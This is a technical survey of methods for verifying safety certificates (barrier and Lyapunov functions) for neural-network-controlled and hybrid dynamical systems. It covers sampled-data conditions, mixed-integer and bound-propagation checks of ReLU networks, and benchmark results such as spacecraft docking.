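The function B = x² - 1 satisfies the jump condition, because x doesn't change at a jump, but it violates the flow condition. Its Lie derivative is now 2xu, where u is the held input. If the system starts at x = 1, then two time units later the state is x = -1, u = -1, τ = 2. At that point B = 0 and Ḃ = 2, so the state is crossing the barrier.

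This B fails for short holding times too, even though the system is then safe. The flow condition also covers combinations such as x = 1 and u = 1, which never occur if h is below 2. A certificate for the sampled system therefore has to depend on u and τ as well. For h = 1, a valid choice is

B(x, u, τ) = (x - uτ)² + (x + u(1 - τ))² - 1.

The first bracket is the state at the last sample, and the second is the state at the next one. Neither changes between samples, so Ḃ is 0 everywhere, which satisfies Kong and colleagues' condition with λ = 0. Just before a jump, the second bracket equals x, so B is at least x² - 1. Just after the jump, the brackets are x and 0, so B equals x² - 1. The jump therefore cannot increase B. B is also positive wherever |x| > 1, because x lies between the two bracketed values.

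For a neural controller, the jump sets u to π(x), so the network appears only in the jump condition. The flow condition involves only the physical model with a constant input, which makes it easier to check. But the certificate needs an extra variable for each control input and another for the clock.

A simpler option is to look only at the samples, where the next state is x' = (1 - h)x. The barrier B = x² - 1 passes the discrete-time step condition for h up to 2 and fails for h = 2.5. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) states its barrier conditions in this discrete-time form. Such a certificate does not cover motion between samples, such as that of a pendulum that completes exactly one swing per sampling period and so appears motionless at the samples.

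A third option is to keep the continuous-time function and add a safety margin for the motion between samples. *Courteous MPC for Autonomous Driving with CBF-inspired Risk Assessment* (2024) gives a condition of this kind for control barrier functions. In its linear form and with the sign converted, each sampled state and its input must satisfy

Ḃ ≤ -γB - Lvh.

Here v is the system's top speed, and L is a Lipschitz constant for the terms of the inequality. In the example, with |x| and |u| at most 1 and γ = 2, L is 6 and v is 1. The condition becomes -2x² ≤ -2x² + 2 - 6h, which holds for h up to 1/3. This margin is easy to compute but very conservative, since the system is safe for h up to 2. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) instead puts the margin on the change in the barrier function from one sample to the next, and proves that the system is also safe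 between samples.

*From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) models the clock explicitly and proves safety by formal deduction. At each sample, the controller may choose any input from a set that depends on the state. The proof would therefore cover a neural controller whose outputs always stay in that set. Jiang's *Verifying AI-controlled Hybrid Systems* models a sampled neural controller directly, but computes reachable sets rather than a barrier certificate.

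### One certificate for two modes

Peruffo and colleagues tested their counterexample loop on a switched system in which the mode depends on the sign of x:

- where x < 0, ẋ = y and ẏ = -x - 0.5x³
- where x ≥ 0, ẋ = y and ẏ = x - 0.25y²

The domain is a disc of radius 2 around the origin. The initial set is a disc of radius 0.5 around (-1, -1), and the unsafe set is a disc of the same size around (1, 1).

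The same function is used for both modes. The system has no resets, so the jump condition holds automatically, and the function only has to satisfy each mode's flow condition in that mode's half of the plane. The network has three hidden units and computes a quadratic polynomial.

The reported run took eight rounds, with 9.0 seconds of learning and 15.5 seconds of checking in Z3. This was unusually long, since the loop averaged 1.9 rounds over 100 runs, with a range from one to ten. SOSTOOLS found a polynomial for the same model in 12.3 seconds, and Z3 verified it in 0.11 seconds, so the neural method was not faster here.

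However, the model as printed is unsafe. A trajectory that starts at (-0.7, -0.7), in the initial set, moves left, curves up and back through (0, 1.02), and reaches (1, 1.22), inside the unsafe disc. It stays in the domain throughout, so no valid certificate exists.

The program probably ran a different version of the model from the printed one. For example, if the first flow applied where y ≥ 0 and the second where y < 0, every initial state would move down and to the left forever, and the system would be safe. The timings may well be right for the version the program used, but they do not apply to the printed one.

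### ReLU certificates with two hidden layers

*Synthesizing ReLU Neural Networks with Two Hidden Layers as Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents SyntheBC, a tool for hybrid systems whose jumps can include resets. Its certificates are ReLU networks with exactly two hidden layers.

The flow condition would be harder to check with a third hidden layer because it involves the network's slope. The slope of a ReLU network depends on which units are on, so a solver can represent it with variables that are 0 or 1. With two hidden layers, the slope contains products of two such variables, one from each layer, and the optimiser Gurobi can handle these quadratic terms. A third layer would produce products of three variables.

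The program simulates trajectories long enough to include several jumps and trains the network to be at most 0 at every point on them, without a separate loss term for the jump condition. This covers the jumps that occur in simulation, but the jump condition also applies to guard states that no trajectory visits, so the final check has to cover those states.

SyntheBC checks each condition by solving mixed-integer programs. For the jump condition, it puts two copies of the network into one program, one for the state before the jump and one for the state after it. The solver, Gurobi, maximises the output of the second copy while keeping the output of the first at most 0. If the maximum is at most 0, the condition holds. Otherwise, training resumes with new samples around the violation.

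Gurobi returns the best value it has found and a bound on how far that value is from the true optimum. SyntheBC accepts the sign of the value only if the bound is smaller than the value's magnitude. For example, if Gurobi returns -0.5 with a bound below 0.5, the true maximum is also negative.

SyntheBC's theorem allows a separate function for each mode, but the two copies of the network in the jump check share the same weights and do not receive the mode as an input, so one function has to serve every mode. This is sound, but it rules out any system that can safely visit a state in one mode when the same state is unsafe in another. The soundness proof also assumes linear pieces that enclose every curved set and function. SyntheBC relies on Gurobi's automatic approximation for these pieces, and the paper describes a limit on the approximation's error but does not show that it is an enclosure.

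Zhao, Chen and colleagues tested three hybrid systems, each with two state variables. Each certificate has 20 units in the first hidden layer and 16 in the second.

| System | SyntheBC: learning | SyntheBC: checking | Sum of squares: total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 32.6 s | 3.2 s | failed |
| H2 | 45.4 s | 2.9 s | 6.9 s |
| H3 | 91.8 s | 2.0 s | 4.7 s |

The neural certificate is therefore useful on H1, while a quadratic polynomial is enough for the other two and much quicker to find. The earlier neural method that trains on a fixed grid failed on all three, but it is meant for continuous systems, so those failures are little evidence against it.

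SyntheBC also solved seven of eight continuous systems, including a 12-variable quadcopter, for which learning took 292 seconds and checking took 4 seconds. It failed on a three-variable model of HIV transmission, for which the sum-of-squares method found a quadratic certificate in 0.8 seconds. Zhao, Chen and colleagues suggest that the sizes of the initial and unsafe sets may be the cause. The initial set is at most 0.01 wide in each direction, while the unsafe set covers most of a domain about 10 wide.

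### Real resets

*Polynomial Neural Barrier Certificate Synthesis of Hybrid Systems via Counterexample Guidance* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the most extensive tests of learned certificates with resets. The tool, SynHbc, trains a separate polynomial network for each mode. Its jump condition is Bₖ(r(x)) ≤ γ(x)Bₘ(x), where γ is a non-negative polynomial that replaces Prajna and Jadbabaie's fixed σ.

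Training adjusts γ together with the certificate, so the user doesn't have to guess γ. The tool then fixes the candidate functions and checks each condition with a separate convex sum-of-squares program, in which the solver can compute new multipliers.

One example system has two modes and may jump when its state is close to the origin, with resets that move the state. SynHbc found a quadratic function for each mode in three rounds.

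Zhao, Liu and colleagues compared SynHbc with other tools on ten hybrid systems, eight with two state variables and two with three:

| Tool | Hybrid systems solved | Time on solved systems |
|---|---|---|
| SynHbc | 10 of 10 | 1.0 to 43.7 s |
| PENBMI (bilinear) | 5 of 10 | 0.6 to 1.4 s |
| SOSTOOLS and YALMIP, with multipliers fixed in advance | 2 of 10 | 0.2 and 3.0 s |
| Fossil | 1 of 10 | 2.8 s |

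PENBMI was faster than SynHbc on all five systems it solved, so learning had an advantage only on the five that PENBMI did not solve. Fossil scored low mostly because its input format allows switching by region but not general guards and resets.

SynHbc handled continuous systems with up to 23 state variables. Each jump adds a check of the same general kind as the others, so there is no obvious reason the method should be limited to three variables when a system has resets. Larger hybrid systems would be a natural next test. None of the hybrid systems in the SyntheBC and SynHbc experiments has a neural controller.

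Recent work on legged robots handles larger and more realistic jumps, but does not use barrier certificates of this kind. *Differentiable Invariant Sets for Hybrid Limit Cycles with Application to Legged Robots* (2026) converts the hybrid system into a discrete-time map from one step to the next. *HALO* (2026) uses a similar map from one impact to the next, and learns simplified dynamics and regions of attraction, the sets of states from which the robot settles into its gait. An invariant set of such a map constrains the robot only at impacts, so proving that it avoids an obstacle mid-step requires a further argument about the flow.

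Other recent advances concern systems without resets. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Stability Certificates for Linear Switched Systems* (Debauche, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) trains ReLU certificates with a soundness guarantee, but they certify stability in discrete time rather than safety. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) certifies the safety of a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables. Its method requires a discrete-time system in which raising one state variable never lowers any variable at the next step, and it does not cover modes or resets. Among these published examples, the largest system with real resets and a learned barrier certificate still has three state variables.

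## ReLU certificates in discrete time: mixed-integer programs and bound propagation

The discrete-time step condition compares B at two states, x and x', and involves no derivative, so a ReLU network can serve as B even though it has no gradient at its kinks. If the controller is also a ReLU network and the physical model is linear or piecewise linear, B(x') is a piecewise linear function of x. A verifier can find its exact maximum with a mixed-integer program or compute a guaranteed upper bound, which is often faster.

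Take the system x' = x + u on the interval from -3 to 3, with initial states between -1 and 1 and unsafe states where |x| ≥ 2. The controller and the certificate are small ReLU networks:

- u = -0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(-x)
- B(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) - 1

This simplifies by hand to u = -0.5x, x' = 0.5x and B(x) = |x| - 1. If B(x) ≤ 0, then |x'| is at most 0.5 and B(x') is at most -0.5, so B is valid. A verifier has to prove this without the simplification, in a problem with six ReLU units: two in the controller, two in B(x) and two in B(x').

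### A ReLU unit as linear constraints

A mixed-integer linear program maximises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) uses such programs to compare a neural controller with a slower one that is known to be stable. Its encoding of a ReLU unit also works for certificates.

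Let v be the input of the unit and y its output, and suppose v always lies between a < 0 and b > 0. A binary variable s is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The constraints are:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ v
- y ≤ v - a(1 - s)
- y ≤ bs

If s = 1, the second and third constraints give y = v, and the first then requires v ≥ 0. If s = 0, the first and last give y = 0, and the second then requires v ≤ 0. In each case, the remaining constraint has no effect. Together, the constraints allow exactly the pairs (v, y) with y = max(0, v).

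The bounds a and b have to be correct. Schwan and colleagues give the correct formula for a single unit but swap the bounds in their formula for a whole network. Swapping them leaves the constraints with no solution, so a solver would find no violation even for an invalid candidate.

The encoding uses each layer's outputs as the next layer's inputs, and it connects the controller, the plant and the certificate in the same way. A ReLU unit whose input never changes sign needs no binary variable.

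### Maximising B at the next state

Like SyntheBC's check for jumps, the program for the step condition maximises B(x') over all x in the domain with B(x) ≤ 0. In the example it has six binary variables and a maximum of -0.5, reached at x = 1 and x = -1, so the condition holds. Two smaller programs check the signs of B. The maximum of B on the initial states is 0 and its minimum on the unsafe states is 1, so both signs are correct.

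*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* uses the stricter condition B(x') ≤ λB(x), with a fixed λ between 0 and 1. To check this condition, the program maximises B(x') - λB(x) over all states outside the unsafe set, without the constraint B(x) ≤ 0. In the example with λ = 0.5, this difference is -0.5 at every state.

### Branching on the binary variables

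Six binary variables have 64 combinations. Solvers avoid trying them all by using branch and bound. The solver first lets each s take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. The output of a unit can then be anywhere between max(0, v) and the straight line

y = b(v - a)/(b - a),

which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The relaxed program allows more than the true one, so its maximum is an upper bound.

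This bound depends heavily on a and b. In the example, simple interval arithmetic over the whole domain puts x' between -4.5 and 4.5, which gives a relaxed maximum of 3.5 for B(x'). Using the true range of x', -1.5 to 1.5, lowers the relaxed maximum to 0.5, which is still too high for a proof.

The solver then picks a binary variable, sets it to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in another, and solves both relaxations. It discards a copy if the relaxed maximum is at most 0 or the constraints contradict each other, and otherwise branches again. Here the solver has to fix only two of the six binary variables, the ones in B(x'). The largest of the four resulting relaxed maxima is 0, so the condition holds.

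In the worst case the solver discards almost nothing, and n uncertain units lead to about 2ⁿ linear programs. Tighter bounds help in practice, but checking piecewise linear networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth on every network.

### Intervals and linear bounds

Bound propagation replaces the linear programs with much cheaper calculations. The simplest kind pushes an interval through each operation in turn. On the interval from -1 to 1, where B(x) ≤ 0, it works as follows:

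- ReLU(x) and ReLU(-x) are both between 0 and 1.
- So u is between -0.5 and 0.5.
- So x' = x + u is between -1.5 and 1.5.
- ReLU(x') and ReLU(-x') are both between 0 and 1.5, so B(x') ≤ 2.

The bound is correct but useless. The calculation treats x and u as unrelated, although u always pushes x back towards 0. It also lets ReLU(x') and ReLU(-x') both equal 1.5, although one of them is always 0.

Smaller intervals reduce both errors. Between 0.5 and 1, for example, u is between -0.5 and -0.25, so x' is between 0 and 0.75 and B(x') is at most -0.25. The interval from 0 to 0.5 gives the same bound, and the negative side is symmetric, so four intervals of length 0.5 are enough to prove the condition.

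Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each quantity depends on x. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how the verifier α,β-CROWN does this. For a unit whose input v may have either sign, it uses

αv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ b(v - a)/(b - a),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line is the same one that the relaxed mixed-integer program allows.

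To bound u from above on the interval from -1 to 1, we need a lower bound on ReLU(x), because its coefficient is negative, and an upper bound on ReLU(-x). With α = 1 these are x and 0.5 - 0.5x, so

u ≤ -0.5x + 0.5(0.5 - 0.5x) = 0.25 - 0.75x.

Adding x gives x' ≤ 0.25 + 0.25x, which is at most 0.5. By symmetry, x' is at least -0.5. The upper lines for the last two units are then 0.25 + 0.5x' and 0.25 - 0.5x'. Their x' terms cancel, so one pass over the whole interval gives B(x') ≤ -0.5, which is the exact maximum.

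| Method | Pieces | Upper bound on B(x') |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program | 1 | -0.5 (exact) |
| Plain intervals | 1 | 2 |
| Plain intervals | 2 | 0.5 |
| Plain intervals | 4 | -0.25 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | 1 | -0.5 |

With α = 0 the bound is only just good enough, so a verifier that requires a strictly negative bound would have to split the interval in two. The "α" in the verifier's name refers to a procedure that tunes these slopes automatically. Linear bounds are rarely exact on larger networks, because each uncertain unit adds some error and later layers can magnify it.

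A pass through the network takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a graphics processor (GPU) can run tens of thousands of passes at once. Mixed-integer and SMT solvers benefit much less from GPUs, which Li and colleagues give as a main reason these solvers scale poorly.

### Splitting the state space

The states with B(x) ≤ 0 rarely form a box, but α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input. Requiring B(x') ≤ 0 on a whole surrounding box would reject good certificates, including the one in the example, where B(x') is 0.5 at x = 3. Li and colleagues avoid this for Lyapunov functions by verifying an either-or condition. The same method works for B, with the verifier checking that at every x in the box, either B(x) > 0, or B(x') ≤ 0 and x' is still in the box.

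The verifier first searches for a counterexample by following gradients from many starting points. If it finds none, it computes bounds on the whole box, and then splits every box on which it can't prove either alternative. In the example:

1. From -3 to 3, the bounds are B(x') ≤ 0.5 and B(x) ≥ -1, so the verifier splits the interval at 0.
2. From 0 to 3, the bounds are the same, so it splits again at 1.5.
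3. From 0 to 1.5, B(x') is at most -0.25, which proves the second alternative.
4. From 1.5 to 3, B(x) is at least 0.5, which proves the first.

The negative side works the same way, so the proof ends with four boxes after examining seven.

In more dimensions, the verifier also has to choose which side of the box to cut. It can cut the longest side or the one along which the linear bound changes most. The second is usually better because some variables hardly affect the result.

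This is also branch and bound, but it branches on states instead of units. As with dReal, its computation time depends mainly on the number of state variables, whereas the time for branching on units depends mainly on the size of the networks. Splitting the states therefore suits a low-dimensional system with large networks. α,β-CROWN can also branch on units, and for small networks it can pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

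Splitting the state space into boxes works best if the certificate's condition holds with some margin. Linear bounds are exact on a box where no unit changes sign, but on a box that contains a kink, their error is roughly proportional to the box's width. If the margin at a kink is tiny, the verifier may need extremely small boxes there.

### Plants that are not piecewise linear

Most plants contain sines, products or other nonlinear functions. To encode such a function in a mixed-integer program, an engineer bounds it above and below with piecewise linear functions and lets the solver choose any value in between. As with the polynomial error bands, a proof for all of those values covers the real plant, but loose bounds can make a valid certificate fail verification. Tighter bounds need more pieces and so more binary variables.

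Bound propagation encloses each function separately on every box. Between 0 and π the sine curve bends downward, so the chord between two points is a lower bound and a tangent is an upper bound. On the interval from 0 to 1, the chord is up to 0.06 too low, and splitting the interval at 0.5 reduces the largest error to about 0.02. For a product xy, where x is at least a and y is at least c, the expression (x - a)(y - c) is never negative, which gives the linear lower bound xy ≥ cx + ay - ac. The other bounds on a product come from the same argument with different corners of the box. Splitting therefore tightens the enclosure of the plant as well as the networks, without adding binary variables.

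### Docking a spacecraft

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) applies exact checking to a neural controller that docks one spacecraft with another. The state has two position coordinates and two velocities. The controller sets two thrusts of at most 1 newton each on a 12-kilogram craft. The orbital model is linear, so the next state is exactly linear in the current state and the thrusts.

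The curved part of the problem is a speed limit, which depends on the distance d to the target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054·d,

in metres per second and metres. The limit is 0.2 at the target and about 0.22 ten metres away. Speed and distance are both lengths of two-dimensional vectors. To enclose such a length, the method measures how far the vector extends in several fixed directions and takes the largest value. This is never more than the true length. With eight directions it is at most 7.6% too small, so dividing by cos(π/8) gives an upper bound. The method then overestimates the speed and underestimates the distance, so it treats some safe states as unsafe but never the reverse.

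The task is reach-while-avoid: the craft must reach a square of side 0.7 metres around the target without first breaking the speed limit or drifting too far away. The certificate V must be at most 1 on the initial states and at least 1.00001 on the unsafe ones. Wherever V is at most 1 outside the goal, each step must lower it by at least 10⁻⁷. B = V - 1 is therefore a barrier certificate until the craft docks. The required decrease is so small that rounding errors in the solver could matter. It also gives a very loose bound on docking time. If V never falls below -10, the proof guarantees docking within 110 million steps, while most of the controllers tested in simulation needed 50 to 60.

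Mandal and colleagues trained networks of seven sizes by reinforcement learning and simulated each from 4,000 random starts, but this didn't settle which controllers were safe. A network with two layers of 64 units docked safely every time, while one with two layers of 32 broke the speed limit in 95% of its runs. They also tried two other kinds of proof. One looked for a property that holds over a few steps, such as a shrinking distance, but the craft often has to make more elaborate manoeuvres near the target. The other divided the states into cells, but this produced false loops among cells where the craft hardly moves.

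The proofs used a controller with two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units and a certificate with two layers of 30. The certificate appears twice in the step condition, so the check involves 160 units, before adding any for the thrust and speed limits. These 160 units have about 10⁴⁸ on-off combinations. The verifier was Marabou, a sound and complete tool for piecewise linear networks, with the optimiser Gurobi as a back end. It ran on ordinary processors inside a CEGIS loop that retrained the controller and the certificate together.

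### Filtering and composition

The basic loop almost always failed, so Mandal and colleagues made two changes. The first, filtering, fixes V at -10 in the goal and at 1.2 on the unsafe set, and uses the network everywhere else. This guarantees the right values on the unsafe set and makes training easier near the goal. Without the filter, a newly initialised network may give goal states high values, so a step into the goal can increase V.

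Even with the filter, Marabou still has to prove that every step from a state with V at most 1 stays out of the unsafe set and either lowers V enough or ends in the goal.

The table shows the results of five runs for each starting square, with a limit of 12 hours per run. The craft starts at rest.

| Starting square | Unfiltered: successes | Filtered: successes | Filtered: average time |
|---|---|---|---|
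| 1 m either side of the target | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.4 h |
| 2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.9 h |
| 3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.8 h |
| 4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – |

The second change, composition, builds a chain of controllers. The first covers a small square around the target. The next starts from a larger square and only has to reach a state where the first certificate is at most 1. From there the first controller takes over, and its proof covers the rest of the trajectory. Each new check includes the previous stage's certificate but no earlier ones, so the checks don't keep growing as stages are added.

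A chain of five controllers reached 11 metres:

| Stage | Starting square | Fastest total time | Average total time | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 m | 1.0 h | 1.8 h | 2 of 5 |
| 2 | 5 m | 1.8 h | 3.0 h | 5 of 5 |
| 3 | 7 m | 2.5 h | 2.8 h | 5 of 5 |
| 4 | 9 m | 3.6 h | 4.4 h | 5 of 5 |
| 5 | 11 m | 5.7 h | 7.7 h | 5 of 5 |

Each total counts only the fastest run of every earlier stage. Therefore, 5.7 hours is realistic for someone who runs five attempts in parallel at each stage and continues with the first to finish, but the total computation is several times larger.

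Composition convincingly improves the results, since a single certificate never worked beyond 3 metres and every later stage of the chain succeeded in all five runs. The task is still much easier than the original benchmark, in which the craft starts 150 metres away and the controller has two layers of 256 tanh units. The user also has to choose the intermediate squares by hand, and Mandal and colleagues leave a general method for choosing them to future work.

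### Lyapunov functions checked on GPUs

The largest recent results with bound propagation concern stability, but they need almost the same check. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train a controller and a Lyapunov function V together. For every state x in a box with V(x) < ρ, the verifier must prove that

V(x') ≤ (1 - κ)V(x), and x' is in the box,

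where κ is a small positive constant. As before, V - c is then a barrier certificate for any positive c below ρ that separates the initial set from the unsafe set.

The stability check is harder than a barrier check because V has to decrease everywhere, including near the equilibrium, where both sides of the inequality approach 0. A barrier check only requires B(x') ≤ 0, which normally holds with plenty of slack near the equilibrium. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), which uses α,β-CROWN to verify networks trained on counterexamples, changes the splitting rule so that boxes tend to be cut at the equilibrium.

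Shi and colleagues train on boxes of states instead of single states. For each box, they compute a guaranteed upper bound on the violation and adjust the networks to lower that bound. After each pass through the data, they split the boxes whose bound is still positive. Counterexample training can remove every violation it finds and still produce networks with loose bounds, which take a long time to verify. Training on the bounds avoids much of this problem. The verifier also starts from the final boxes, at least 94% of which need no further splitting.

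The table compares this method with the 2024 counterexample method. "Region" is the volume of the verified set of states, and the last column counts the boxes that α,β-CROWN examined for the newer method.

| System (state variables) | Counterexamples: time | Region | Training on boxes: time | Region | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 33 s | 239 | 1.8 s | 505 | 12 |
| Pendulum, partial measurements (4) | 94 s | 6.3 | 5.3 s | 12.2 | 134,000 |
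| Quadrotor in a plane (6) | 1.1 h | 3.3 | 49 s | 54.4 | 154 million |
| Quadrotor, partial measurements (8) | 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 billion |

On the six-dimensional quadrotor, verification was about 80 times faster, at roughly three million boxes per second. Part of the gain comes from reusing the training boxes. Without them, the check took 144 seconds, and on the eight-dimensional system it did not finish in 12 hours. The times also exclude training, which took 1.5 and 2 hours on the two quadrotors. Li and colleagues report only a fivefold gain in verification speed from this kind of training on the quadrotor, so the speedup depends on which models are compared.

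The volumes can also mislead, because a region with 16 times the volume in six dimensions is only about 1.6 times as wide in each direction. The verified set for the six-dimensional quadrotor fills about 1% of its box, and the one for the eight-dimensional system about 0.1%. For a barrier certificate, the verified set must contain all the required initial states, and these experiments do not test whether it does.

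Exact mixed-integer programs remain competitive on some problems. In a small comparison by Chen and colleagues, they were at least as reliable as α,β-CROWN on a six-dimensional quadrotor.

The cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP tests the step condition more directly. Ladner and colleagues describe nine control tasks with two to six state variables and two certificates for each, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. Each problem combines the plant, controller and certificate in a single network. The verifier must show, for all states in a bounded region, that the certified set respects the safety constraints and that the system cannot leave it. α,β-CROWN came first overall in the 2026 contest, but that ranking covers many benchmarks, including image classifiers, so it is weak evidence of performance on certificates.

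None of these systems has more than eight state variables. The number of boxes grew from 154 million to 2.7 billion between the two quadrotor problems, so a few more dimensions could require much more computation, although the two problems differ in more than dimension. Shi and colleagues suggest splitting on the networks' internal units during training as well, which would make the amount of computation depend less on the number of state variables.

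## ReLU certificates in continuous time: checking the pieces of the boundary

In continuous time, the barrier condition uses the Lie derivative, which a ReLU network doesn't have at its kinks. The barrier usually crosses many kinks, even though they fill almost none of the state space, and a trajectory could escape at one, so exact methods split the barrier into flat pieces and check each piece, including its edges. Smooth networks have no kinks, but their gradients are harder to bound, a problem Vertovec and colleagues work on.

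### Linear pieces

One candidate barrier for the system ẋ = -x + 0.5y, ẏ = -y - 0.5x is B = |x| + |y| - 1. A network with four ReLU units computes B as ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(-y) - 1. The set B ≤ 0 is a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1).

While no unit switches on or off, a ReLU network is linear, apart from a constant. Each on-off pattern applies on a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, because every unit's input is also linear there and "on" and "off" are linear inequalities. A network with N units has up to 2ᴺ patterns, although most never occur. In this example the polyhedra are the four quadrants:

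| Quadrant | Gradient of B | Ḃ | Largest value on the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 | (1, 1) | -1.5x - 0.5y | -0.5, at (0, 1) |
| x ≤ 0, y ≥ 0 | (-1, 1) | 0.5x - 1.5y | -0.5, at (-1, 0) |
| x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 | (-1, -1) | 1.5x + 0.5y | -0.5, at (0, -1) |
| x ≥ 0, y ≤ 0 | (1, -1) | -0.5x + 1.5y | -0.5, at (1, 0) |

Each quadrant includes its edges, so the table covers every corner twice. At (0, 1), the rate of change of B is -0.5 on the upper right piece and -1.5 on the upper left piece. The velocity there is (0.5, -1), which takes the state into the upper right quadrant, so B falls at a rate of 0.5.

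### Pointing into a set at a corner

The tangent cone makes this precise without a gradient. A velocity v belongs to the tangent cone of a set at a point p if the distance from p + tv to the set becomes negligible compared with t as t shrinks to 0. In the middle of a flat side, the cone contains every velocity that doesn't point outward. At the corner (0, 1) of the diamond, it contains the velocities that satisfy both sides' inequalities, v₁ + v₂ ≤ 0 and -v₁ + v₂ ≤ 0. The velocity (0.5, -1) satisfies both.

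Nagumo's theorem also applies at corners. If solutions are unique, trajectories that start in a closed set stay in it exactly when the velocity at every boundary point is in the set's tangent cone at that point.

At an inward corner, a continuous vector field that is safe all along the boundary must satisfy both sides' inequalities, even though the tangent cone there includes velocities that satisfy only one. For example, let B = min(x, y), so that the set B ≤ 0 contains every state with x ≤ 0 or y ≤ 0. The tangent cone at the origin contains (-1, 1), because that velocity leads into the half with x ≤ 0. But a continuous field with this velocity at the origin also points upward just to the right of the origin, and there it leads out of the set.

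Ren and colleagues use this fact to show that a closed loop cannot leave the set B ≤ 0 if and only if, at every barrier point of every valid piece, edges included, the dot product of the piece's gradient and the vector field is at most 0. A piece is valid if the barrier cuts through the inside of its polyhedron or runs along a whole side of it.

Linear pieces that touch the barrier only at a corner don't need to be checked, and including them can reject a valid certificate. For example, let B = |x| + y - 0.9·ReLU(y), with constant velocity (1, -1). The set B ≤ 0 is the wedge y ≤ -|x|, which no trajectory leaves. The upper right quadrant touches the wedge only at the origin, but its gradient there, (1, 0.1), gives a Lie derivative of 0.9, so a check that included this piece would reject B.

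The theorem also assumes that the boundary is regular, meaning that B is negative everywhere inside the set and 0 exactly on its boundary, and that the set has no isolated points or infinitely thin parts. The function B = |x| + |y| breaks this assumption, because B ≤ 0 only at the origin. Each quadrant touches that point only at a corner, so there are no valid pieces to check. The condition then holds for every system, even ẋ = 1, which leaves the origin immediately. Training is unlikely to produce such a case by chance, because it would need a kink or a plateau at a height of exactly 0, but the published algorithm doesn't test for it.

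### When the input is still free

Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, consider the harder case in which the controller is not fixed. They use the same diamond with the system ẋ = x + u, ẏ = -x + 5y and no limit on u. On the upper right side, Ḃ = u + 5y, so any u ≤ -5y is safe. On the upper left side, any u ≥ 5y - 2x is safe. At the corner (0, 1), these conditions become u ≤ -5 and u ≥ 5, so no input satisfies both.

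A verifier that checked only the interiors of the pieces would accept this function. But a controller would push the state left on one side of the corner and right on the other, and y would keep growing regardless of the input.

Checking the closed pieces always catches this when the controller is fixed and continuous, because the two sides share one velocity at the corner and the check tests it against both inequalities. With a free input, the verifier could use a different input for each side, so it must also check every place where pieces meet.

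Zhang and colleagues derive an exact condition that requires, at each barrier point, an allowed input that sends the state into at least one of the adjoining polyhedra, or along its edge, without increasing B there. At an outward corner, one input must therefore satisfy the inequalities of all the pieces that meet. At an inward corner the condition is weaker, but a continuous controller must still satisfy all the inequalities, for the reason given above.

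The paper's lemma for a given controller should require the controller to be continuous, but it does not. Take ẋ = u and B = x, with u = -1 at x = 0 and u = 1 everywhere else. The velocity points inward at the only boundary point, but the trajectory x(t) = t - 1 is there only for an instant and continues into x > 0. The paper's safety filter prevents this particular failure because it also limits how fast B can rise just inside the boundary.

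The method uses Farkas's lemma to decide whether a suitable input exists. A system of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some combination of them with non-negative weights is a contradiction. At the corner of the diamond, adding u + 5 ≤ 0 and -u + 5 ≤ 0 gives 10 ≤ 0. The verifier searches for a state and a set of weights that produce such a contradiction. This search is in general a nonlinear program, and a local solver may not find the optimum.

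A function that fails with one controller may still work if the input is left free. In an obstacle-avoidance problem, dReal rejected a network with 32 units because the given steering law made B rise at a rate of 1.30 at one state near the barrier. With no steering, B would have fallen slightly there. The network is a valid control barrier function, although not a barrier certificate for that steering law.

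### Finding the pieces

The 2023 algorithm first divides the state space into boxes and uses bound propagation to discard those where B cannot be 0. In each remaining box, it uses interval bounds to find which units might switch. It lists the possible on-off patterns and uses a linear program to test whether the piece for each pattern contains a point where B = 0. It then checks the pieces that do, along with their intersections.

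| System (state variables) | Hidden layers × units | Boundary pieces | Total time | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux (2) | 1 × 32 | 20 | 0.3 s | 1.3 s |
| Darboux (2) | 1 × 1,024 | 548 | 108 s | none in 3 h |
| Darboux (2) | 2 × 512 | 1,150 | 620 s | none in 3 h |
| Obstacle (3) | 2 × 64 | 6,545 | 3.3 h | none in 6 h |
| Spacecraft (6) | 3 × 8 | 270 | 89 s | not applicable |
| Spacecraft (6) | 3 × 32 | 207,405 | 3.9 h | not applicable |

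These certificates are much larger than those dReal could handle. In two dimensions the barrier is a curve, so even a thousand units cut it into only a few hundred pieces. In six dimensions it is a five-dimensional surface, and 96 units cut it into more than 200,000 pieces. Finding the pieces took most of the time in every row.

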